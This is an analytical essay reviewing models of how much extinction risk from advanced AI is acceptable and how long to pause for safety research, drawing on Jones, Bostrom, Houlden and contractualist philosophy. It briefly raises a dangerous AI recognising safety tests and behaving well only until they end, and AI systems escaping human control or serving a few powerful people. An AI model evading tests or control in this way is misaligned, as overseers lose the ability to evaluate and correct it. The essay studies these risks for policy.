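Even for a selfish person, the acceptable risk depends on how many years they have left. If later years count as much as earlier ones, an 80-year-old American with 8.4 years left should accept up to a 54% risk of immediate death for a treatment that adds ten years, while a 30-year-old with 50 years left should accept only up to 17%. This conflict between older and younger people doesn't appear in a model where everyone has the same life expectancy.

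For anyone who cares about other people, it also matters whether anyone survives. Jones concedes that his model treats 10% of the population dying and a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two should be treated differently, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show where the difference comes from. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance of extinction. A selfish person values next year's consumption at (1 − M)(1 − m) of this year's, so the two risks count equally. Someone who cares about a whole family line, in which births add a fraction b each year, values it at

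(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only 1 − M remains, because children make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version, in which a child only partly replaces a parent because it carries half of the parent's genes. Ordinary deaths then count, but less than extinction.

A population of 8 billion lives 8 billion years of life every year, whether its members die at 80 or at 160. If the population would be the same size with or without AI, a planner who cares only about total years of life gains nothing from longer lives, and Jones's figure for the acceptable risk falls from 29% back to 4.9%. That planner overlooks something, because most people think it matters to a woman of 60 whether she lives to 90, even if a baby would otherwise take her place. But justifying the larger risks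 still requires either special concern for people who already exist or a belief that longer lives would make the population larger.

In Jones's own model, lower mortality makes the population larger, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, and the planner counts this as a benefit. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that future generations count for more, the acceptable risk with halved mortality and infinite consumption rises above 90%. Without the fall in mortality, the acceptable risk drops to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. Jones also tries a version without discounting in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population and justifies a 50% risk. These results depend on the assumptions about births, and people who expect to live to 200 might have fewer children or have them much later.

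Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that the usual case for extinction being uniquely bad in the long run relies on the population partly recovering from smaller catastrophes. If a plague killed a tenth of humanity and the population never made up the loss, every later generation would be a tenth smaller, which is as large an expected loss as a 10% chance of extinction. Most people who die of ageing, however, have already had any children they were going to have, so their deaths hardly reduce later generations. For anyone who counts future people, those deaths are therefore much less bad than the same expected number of deaths from extinction.

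Psychological research is little help in choosing between these views. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic note in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to risks that kill as many over a longer period, and that researchers often call this a bias. But Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more against such an aversion than for it. Besides, disasters that leave survivors are a poor guide to how people should think about extinction.

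Growiec and Prettner also conclude that people who come to believe extinction risk is high have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They accept that this effect should be weaker for safety work, because successful safety work makes it more likely that there will be a future. The effect applies in full to slow medical research. If extinction risk is 5% a year, there is only a 36% chance that anyone will be alive to use a treatment due in 20 years.

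### What happens if the AI waits

Jones's first model assumes that growth stops when the AI does. Houlden instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, so AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would destroy a richer future. In the case most affected, with nearly logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. In another case, the planner no longer starts it. Houlden's change matters much less if AI raises growth to 30%.

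Houlden also lets the planner pause for safety work. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% can raise the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but in most cases it slightly reduces that value because people wait longer for the benefits of growth. When the planner can choose the length of the pause, and the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Houlden originally reported that more risk-averse planners should not pause at all, but announced in August 2025 that the code had missed the best solutions and that a corrected version favours pausing in some of those cases. The option to pause also lowers the risk that a planner should accept today, since a gamble that is better than having no AI may still be worse than a safer gamble later.

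However, stagnation has its own dangers, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models that treat it as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further progress can reduce the total risk by producing defences sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for them. Suppose nuclear weapons and engineered viruses add a 0.2% extinction risk each year, and AI would remove it. The extinction risk from AI that Jones's planner would accept for halved mortality then rises from 25% to 32%.

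How much a pause helps depends on how quickly safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it, a figure based on forecasters' judgement. If a company first put all its computing power into safety research, the hazard from which that probability is calculated would halve every 2.9 months, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, then to 29%, 16%, 8% and 4%.

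It would take about seven months for the risk to fall to the 25% that Jones's planner accepts in exchange for halved mortality, and about 14 months for it to fall to the 4.9% that the planner accepts for wealth alone. Both waits would double if safety research were half as productive. These estimates ignore any danger from existing systems during the wait and treat loss of control as if it meant extinction.

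## How long should people now alive wait for safer AI?

If safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous every month, delaying its launch may be better than either launching it now or never launching it. But people would die during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how long a delay would be best for people already alive, judging each option by how long and how well they would live.

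### Launch now or never

The simplest version leaves out the option of waiting. Without superintelligence, the average person lives another 40 years. With it, people stop ageing and live another 1,400 years on average, unless the launch kills everyone, which has probability x. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how much life superintelligence adds. If it added only 20 years to a remaining 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

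One objection to this arithmetic is that killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would also raise the average, from 40 years to 42. Bostrom replies that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, which does not make a 97% risk acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not.

### When to stop waiting

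In Bostrom's timing model, people can launch at any moment and the risk falls while they wait. It uses four quantities:

- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which that probability falls. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

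After t years, a person is still alive with probability e^(−m₀t), and a launch would kill everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt). Average remaining life is the time lived before the launch plus the time lived after it:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The best moment to launch is when E(t) stops rising. Setting its slope to zero, and writing p for the risk at that moment, gives

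rp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how much the risk falls in another year of waiting. On the right, m₀(1 − p) is the share of people who would die during that year but would have survived a launch. The small m₁ comes off because a year of waiting is also a year of life. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The wait is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to that level:

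t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk from launching advanced AI is 50% today and falls each year by 10% of its previous level, the best wait for people now alive is about 9.4 years. The risk at launch would then be about 19%.

People wait until the risk falls to 19%, however high it starts, and then launch. If it starts at 80%, they wait 13.8 years. If it is already below 19%, they launch at once. The table shows how the answer varies with the speed of safety progress.

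| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when progress on safety is fast, because the work is soon done, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is at most about 9.6 years at any constant rate of progress. It is much longer only if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years, although Bostrom's table lists 14.3, apparently by mistake.

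### The price of a year's delay

By the same condition, a year's delay is worthwhile in this model only if it cuts the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points when the risk is already low. At a risk of 50%, a cut of 1.2 points is enough, because half of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

These figures overstate the harm of delay. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, but the real number is about 63 million, or 0.77% of the population. People have about 40 years left on average, as the model assumes, but most are young enough that their risk of dying is low now and will rise later, so far fewer die during a short delay than the model implies.

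At the real death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a low risk by about 0.7 percentage points. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people would launch after about 20 years instead of 9.4, when the risk is 6% instead of 19%. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they grew older, so the best wait is between 9.4 and about 20 years. This correction supports a longer wait and matters more than most of the refinements Bostrom adds to the model.

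Even so, someone who cares only about people now alive should not delay a year to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 8.2 million of them in expectation, while 63 million would die during the year, most of whom an earlier superintelligence might have saved. Barnett's point that delay deprives living people of medical advances is therefore a strong objection to long delays for tiny gains in safety. Someone would accept that delay only if they thought extinction was at least about eight times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, which is easy to believe on the impersonal view.

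Binder (2021) had already studied the trade-off for humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In this model, the danger of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered virus, destroys humanity first. People should launch AGI once waiting another year would raise the chance of surviving the launch by a smaller percentage than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, and the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait 31 years, by which time the AI risk is just under 2%.

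Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, since they will die of something else if they wait too long. Better safety techniques could then make catastrophe more likely. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 50%. A technique that lowers the risk from 60% to 40% would lead the developer to launch, raising the chance of catastrophe from zero to 40%.

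### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Adding 1,400 years to a 20-year-old's life may not be 35 times as valuable as adding 40 years. Bostrom tests several other ways of valuing long lives. The table adds them one at a time, assuming an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
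| Life after launch also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People also risk-averse about length of life | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting matters because most of the promised years of life are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth 18, so even full rejuvenation justifies a risk of at most 44%.

If safety hardly improves, discounting also leads to waits that are too long to make sense for people now alive. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. Fewer than 3% of people now alive would live to benefit, so for nearly all of them this is the same as never launching.

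A better life after the launch strengthens the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good future would justify launching at once only if the risk were below about 34%. If the risk started at 50%, it would still be best to wait 3.6 years.

The prospect of a better life after the launch can also change whether a higher discount rate lengthens or shortens the wait. If life after the launch is no better than life before it, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

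Risk aversion here applies to years of life, whereas in Jones's model it applied to wealth. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He uses a level of risk aversion from health economics at which a doubled lifespan is worth about 1.7 times as much. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but, without discounting, would accept about a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life. To refuse a 50% risk, they would have to consider those 1,400 years, 35 times as much life, worth less than twice as much. Some people may well feel that way about a future they can hardly imagine.

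### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The basic model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress is more likely to come in a burst after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone releases it widely. Researchers can study only weaker systems until that system exists, but then they can examine it directly, test its behaviour in controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow.

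In his main example, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. A system that starts with a 50% risk would reach 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table above, the best pause for this system is 1.3 years. It is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

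All of these pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the results depend largely on the guess about when the burst of progress will end. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead of 5% in the third stage, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would be 4.1 years instead of 1.3. There is little evidence for either rate because nobody has yet been able to study a superintelligence.

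Bostrom also considers what happens if people can choose how quickly they reach this stage. Suppose it would normally take five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year. If the risk today is 50%, it is best to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If it is 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years. He sums up the general lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the capability quickly and then take care over using it.

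This advice is dangerous if developers hurry but then fail to pause. In the same example, the risk at launch is 26% if they hurry and then pause, 39% if they take the full five years and do not pause, and 50% if they hurry and do not pause. A race makes failing to pause more likely, because a company that has spent years trying to beat its rivals may be unwilling to stop when it is ahead. The model also treats the period before release as safe, although a company could lose control of a system that it uses only internally.

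The length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on what people learn during it, so Bostrom adds safety tests. In his model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. Leaving aside the reduction from the safety work itself, passing one test would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing one would raise it to about 80%.

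When tests are available, the best plan is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. In the main example, a system with a true initial risk of 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with a risk of 99% launches after 8.9 years. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a version with faster progress in the third stage, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly.

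The tests in the model are infrequent and crude, so better ones could help more. But real tests may be less reliable in one way, because a dangerous system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which cannot happen in the model. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

### If medicine advances anyway

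People die while they wait for safer AI, so lower death rates justify a longer wait. Bostrom considers a case in which mortality falls to the level of healthy 20-year-olds once a capable system exists but before it is launched. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause in his main example grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it is 80%. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pauses at this lower mortality are 15 years for the 50% risk and 34 years for the 80% risk.

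The treatment would not have to exist yet. Suppose people became confident that it would arrive in five years and slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because their annual risk would be a tenth of today's for the last 45 years.

AI systems that fall just short of superintelligence might also raise death rates, by spreading biological weapons or helping to start a war. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates at that stage is more likely to be a rise than a fall. If mortality doubled, the best pause for an initial risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

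Critics complain that the paper assigns no probability to medical progress without superintelligence, although the choice between building superintelligence now or never depends heavily on that probability. If ordinary medicine had a 1% chance each year of ending ageing, average remaining life without superintelligence would rise from 40 years to about 430, since many people would live to receive the treatment. The highest acceptable risk from building superintelligence would then fall from 97% to 69%. With a yearly chance of 3%, it would fall to 44%.

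The best waiting time changes much less. If people who get the cure never need to gamble on superintelligence, a constant yearly chance of a cure has the same effect in the formula as a discount rate. In the example with a 50% risk, a 1% yearly chance lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 10.1 years, and a 3% chance lengthens it to 11.3. The possibility of a cure is therefore a good reason not to take enormous risks, but only a weak reason to wait much longer if safety is improving quickly.

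In comments on the paper, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, and he thinks the same about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He suspects that present methods might already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He adds that nuclear war or a pandemic could still kill people who had stopped ageing. If people could be made safe individually and collectively, he thinks their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

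### What living people want besides long lives

Many critics object to the moral basis of the model more than to its numbers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions others may use to justify a race. Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But when the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would carelessly quote the paper as an argument for going faster, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

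Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He thinks few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. Kulveit points out that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to make sense to them. A person can want all these things without believing that future people matter for their own sake.

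Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting and concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could also help people understand the world, which most of them already find baffling. But he calls it lame that he did not analyse the wish for humanity to survive.

That wish could change the answer a great deal even if it were fairly weak. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4 in the example with a 50% risk, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Around the launch date that is best for living people, a longer wait reduces their life expectancy only slightly, because the greater safety nearly offsets the deaths the wait causes. It still lowers the chance of extinction substantially.

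How much people care about the long-term future is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in reply to Bostrom that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died. Governments also plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on their present citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Another commenter cites survey research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The evidence suggests that most people care about the future to some extent, but it does not show how much of their own lives they would give up for it.

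Habryka's most striking objection is that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that people with 40 years left could try something with a chance s of giving them 1,400 years and a chance x of killing everyone, and that nothing would change otherwise. They would gain on average if

1,360 × s > 40 × x.

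A 1% chance of success would justify a 34% chance of extinction. If three generations in a row had each taken that risk, humanity would have had about a 30% chance of surviving all three.

Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may deserve a place in a more complex view, like one party in a parliament. That is a reasonable answer, and philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies. But it means that the waits in his tables are better read as the shortest that concern for living people might justify than as the best waits overall.

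Another criticism is that the model has only two outcomes, a long good life or death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper worries that an AI system might obey a few powerful people, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replies that nobody would need human servants once machines did every job better. The first answers that powerful people may want to dominate others even when it brings no economic benefit.

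Misery that lasted for centuries would affect the calculation more than extinction. If such a life were as bad as the 1,400-year life is good, each percentage point of its probability would count as much as two points of extinction risk. With a 10% chance of that outcome, the highest acceptable extinction risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 77%. The effect on timing would depend on whether a delay made this outcome less likely. Better safety research might not make it less likely, since it would also help a tyrant control an AI system.

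### Would a pause ever end?

In the models, people choose a launch date and stick to it, but a real pause might last much longer than planned. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water because the next minute always seems a better time. Governments could likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived.

A pause could last too long even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because others replace them before they are old, they personally lose little by waiting. At a yearly risk of dying of 0.3%, roughly that of a 40-year-old in a rich country, the formula implies launching once the risk from AI falls to about 2%. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, this means waiting 30 years instead of 9.4.

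The same calculation can include the chance that a pause becomes permanent. With an initial risk of 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910. If the pause never ended, people would have only 40 years left. The pause is therefore worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 24%.

With an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is only eight months and adds less than one year to average remaining life. Even a one in 1,000 chance that the pause becomes permanent would cancel that gain. So for people now alive, the danger of a permanent pause is a strong argument against pausing for a small improvement in safety, but a fairly weak one when the risk is high. On the impersonal view, a permanent pause would be less harmful than extinction, because later generations would still live and could end the pause.

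How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are now a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, and might exempt military projects or drive work abroad. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would avoid some of those problems but would leave no one free to restart development. He thinks competition would probably prevent a permanent delay in most other cases.

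Habryka thinks it quite unlikely that humanity would never build superintelligence. He expects that, without it, people would develop safer technologies and become much better at governing themselves. Neither he nor Bostrom gives a probability. Past moratoriums are a poor guide because few technologies have had such large potential benefits or risks.

AI might also advance very suddenly after a pause if companies kept improving chips and algorithms during it. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept another when it would do more good. These are reasons to plan the end of a pause before it begins, for example by setting a date or agreeing on safety tests that would allow work to resume. Bostrom accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

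### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A pause like this, by a single leading company, is the kind least likely to become permanent.

If the delay postponed superintelligence by the full six weeks, about 7.3 million people would die in the extra time. For people now alive, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile, assuming superintelligence would have saved all of them. But smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

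If life-saving capabilities also arrive two to three days later, the delay leads to between 350,000 and 520,000 deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths, it would have to cut extinction risk by only 0.004 to 0.006 percentage points. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, that is a reduction of about one part in 2,000. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, although it may do little to make other companies' systems safer.

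On Bostrom's two-phase model, the timing is not ideal, because researchers learn most once they can study the finished system. Two other measures that Amodei announced are closer to Bostrom's advice. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

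## Do people dying now have a stronger claim, and who may take the risk for everyone?

The calculations so far add up everyone's gains and losses, so 1,000 people who each face a 1% risk of death count as much as ten people who are certain to die. Many philosophers think this is unfair to the ten. If they are right, someone dying of old age today may have a stronger claim to help than a comparison of expected deaths suggests.

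### One certain death against many small risks

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between helping two groups. Without help, one hundred Texans will certainly die, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 people in expectation, but it means letting the Texans die and will almost certainly save nobody.

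Health ministries face a similar choice over HIV. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Johann Frick asks whether they may favour drugs for people who already have the virus, even if prevention would save more lives. The patients are identified lives, because doctors know who will die without treatment, while prevention saves statistical lives, because fewer people die but nobody can tell who would have died without it. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argue that there is no moral reason to favour the patients, since all lives have equal worth, but Frick thinks there is one.

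His reason comes from contractualism, the theory that an action is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time and refuse to add them up. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) shows the appeal of this with an example in which a bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but doing so will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are, because none of them would lose anything like what he would.

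Frick extends the idea to risk with a case about a trapped miner, Jones, who will die unless his employer pays for a rescue. The same money, spent on mine safety, could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other workers. That would save two lives in expectation, but Frick would rescue Jones because no worker's claim to a two-point cut in risk is as strong as Jones's claim.

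Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, points out that Frick hesitates when more workers are involved. With 1,000 other workers, rescuing Jones means about 20 expected deaths, and Frick accepts that at some such number the employer should let Jones die. Frick's explanation is that total well-being matters too. Rüger replies that a theory is not worth much if its defenders bring in another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

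Rüger also asks why it should matter that we know the victim's name. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of them made of weak glass. He will either shoot the person in the weak box or fire at the other 25 boxes, slightly disfiguring the people inside. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then under Frick's view she should be spared. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, and each has better prospects if the villain shoots at that one. Under Frick's view, the person inside may then be left to die, although only our knowledge has changed.

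Zameska defends a distinction between certain and possible victims. Someone who will certainly die is an actual person with a complaint, whereas a risk may turn out to harm nobody. One policy may therefore be harder to justify than another with the same expected number of deaths.

### Does a tiny risk of death count for anything?

Many philosophers accept a compromise in which enough serious harms can together outweigh a worse one, but trivial harms cannot. On this view, it is better to save ten people from paralysis than one from death, but no number of headaches outweighs a death. Applying this view to AI safety requires deciding whether a tiny risk of death counts as a serious harm, like paralysis, or a trivial one, like a headache.

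Curran thinks a tiny risk of death is like a headache, too minor to compete with near-certain death. In her example, a philanthropist can pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but each person's chance of survival would improve by only one in two million. Curran compares this to a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. He should cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, she argues, then other people's tiny risks cannot take priority over the dying patients either.

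Arthur also cannot tell the ten patients that he let them die to save 50 others, because the catastrophe will kill either 100 million people or nobody. If each person's risk were independent of everyone else's, Arthur could expect to save about 50 actual people, and Curran thinks that might justify funding the research.

Francis argues that this difference should not matter. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and the government can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. It should clearly save the 800, so each New Yorker's 1 in 10,000 risk must count for something against Ted's certain death. The strength of a person's claim depends on what happens to that person, not on whether their neighbours would die at the same time. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore still count when all eight million live or die together, which is a reason to protect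 New York rather than the Texans.

This is a strong argument, and Curran's view has a serious problem of its own. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million. Removing the risk would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but her reasoning seems to require a government to treat one dying patient instead. Curran admits that this is hard to accept. She replies that a government running many disaster schemes can expect to save someone eventually, and that some methods, such as earthquake-resistant buildings, are known to work. Attempts to influence the very distant future have neither advantage. She also accepts that some readers will see the volcano case as a reason to add up claims after all.

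Work on AI safety over the next few decades is an intermediate case between the volcano and the distant future. Nobody knows how well the work reduces the danger, but the danger may be far greater than one in a million. If the whole effort cut the extinction risk from 10% to 5%, each person's chance of survival would rise by five percentage points, more than twice what each miner stood to gain. But a single donation raises that chance by only a tiny amount. The answer therefore depends partly on whether we assess the donation or the whole effort, as it did for rules that ignore small probabilities.

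### What this means for ageing research

Money for ageing research gives many people a small chance of being saved, rather than rescuing an identified patient. So although people are certain to die of ageing, it doesn't follow that contractualism favours ageing research over AI safety. If the money brings a treatment forward by a day and saves 100,000 people, the average person's chance of being one of them is 1 in 82,000. Even for an 80-year-old, with about a 5% risk of dying each year, the chance is about 1 in 7,300.

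*If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) argues that donors who accept contractualism should satisfy the strongest claims they can per dollar. Even bednets prevent statistical deaths, since at $5 a net and $4,000 per life saved, about one net in 800 saves someone. A 1-in-800 chance of being saved is still a much larger benefit to each recipient than a donor to ageing research or AI safety can usually offer. Someone moved by the certainty of a patient's death should pay for that patient's treatment.

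In the pace decision, by contrast, some of the people who would lose from a delay are easy to identify. A hospice patient with months to live will almost certainly die if superintelligence is delayed by a year. Suppose launching it today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise cures the patient, while another year of work would remove the risk. Launching today gives the patient an 80% chance of a long life instead of almost none. It lowers a healthy young person's chance of survival by about 20 percentage points. If we compare people's claims one at a time, the patient's is the strongest, so the launch goes ahead.

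That conclusion is very hard to accept. The year's delay would save 1.64 billion people in expectation, while about 63 million would die during it. The same reasoning would favour launching at any risk below 50%, even to save one patient. A contractualist could answer that failing to save someone is easier to justify than exposing others to a deadly risk. That is plausible, but it means the certainty of the patient's death cannot decide the question on its own.

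### Why the old should hurry and the young should wait

Bostrom notes that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people are likely to die during a delay, while young and healthy people can wait for a safer system.

His timing model can give an estimate of how far these interests diverge. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and that survivors of the launch live another 1,400 years on average. It replaces his constant death rate with one that is 5% a year at age 80 and doubles every eight years.

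| Person | Best wait for that person | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with about six months to live | None | 50% |
| Aged 80 | 3 years | 37% |
| Aged 50 | 15 years | 11% |
| Aged 30 | 24 years | 4% |

The person with six months to live would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below about 95%. No single launch date suits all four people, so a society has to decide whose interests count most.

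Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, seems to favour launching advanced AI earlier. Sick and poor people are worse off, and they usually have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. People in poor countries die younger and, on average, have fewer years left than people in rich countries. This answers an objection Bostrom considers, that poor countries' younger populations might give their people more time to wait. His argument assumes that the poor would receive the new treatments promptly, and the slow spread of the measles vaccine is a reason to doubt that.

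Age complicates the argument because there are several ways to decide who is worse off.

| Who counts as worse off | Whose interests get more weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | Old and sick people | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | Young people | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier |
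| People who have not yet had about 70 years | Young people | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill both at 30. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The younger child does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far, since either of them would live to 30 without the drug and 50 with it.

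The third measure, the length of a whole life, gives a less obvious result. In rich countries, if life expectancy keeps rising, people now around 80 will have the shortest lives on average, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. In poor countries, many babies die young, so Bostrom does not think it is clear which age group will have the shortest lives there.

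### Is a death at 80 less unfair than a death at 30?

Many people think the young have a stronger claim to be saved than the old. On the "fair innings" view, which the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams discussed in the context of health care, everyone is entitled to something like a normal lifespan. Someone who dies at 30 has missed decades that most people get, while someone who dies at 80 has not. Many people would choose the 30-year-old even if a hospital could give either patient exactly five more years, so the preference isn't only about how much life a treatment would add.

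Applied to AI, the view seems to support waiting, because an early launch could deprive billions of young people of a normal lifespan to give old people a longer one. But Bostrom observes that a fair share depends on what is normal. If people normally lived to 500, someone who died at 80 would also have missed most of a fair share. If they normally lived to 1,400, someone who died at 80 would have had about 6% of the normal span, and someone who died at 30 about 2%. The younger person would still have the stronger claim, but the difference would look much smaller.

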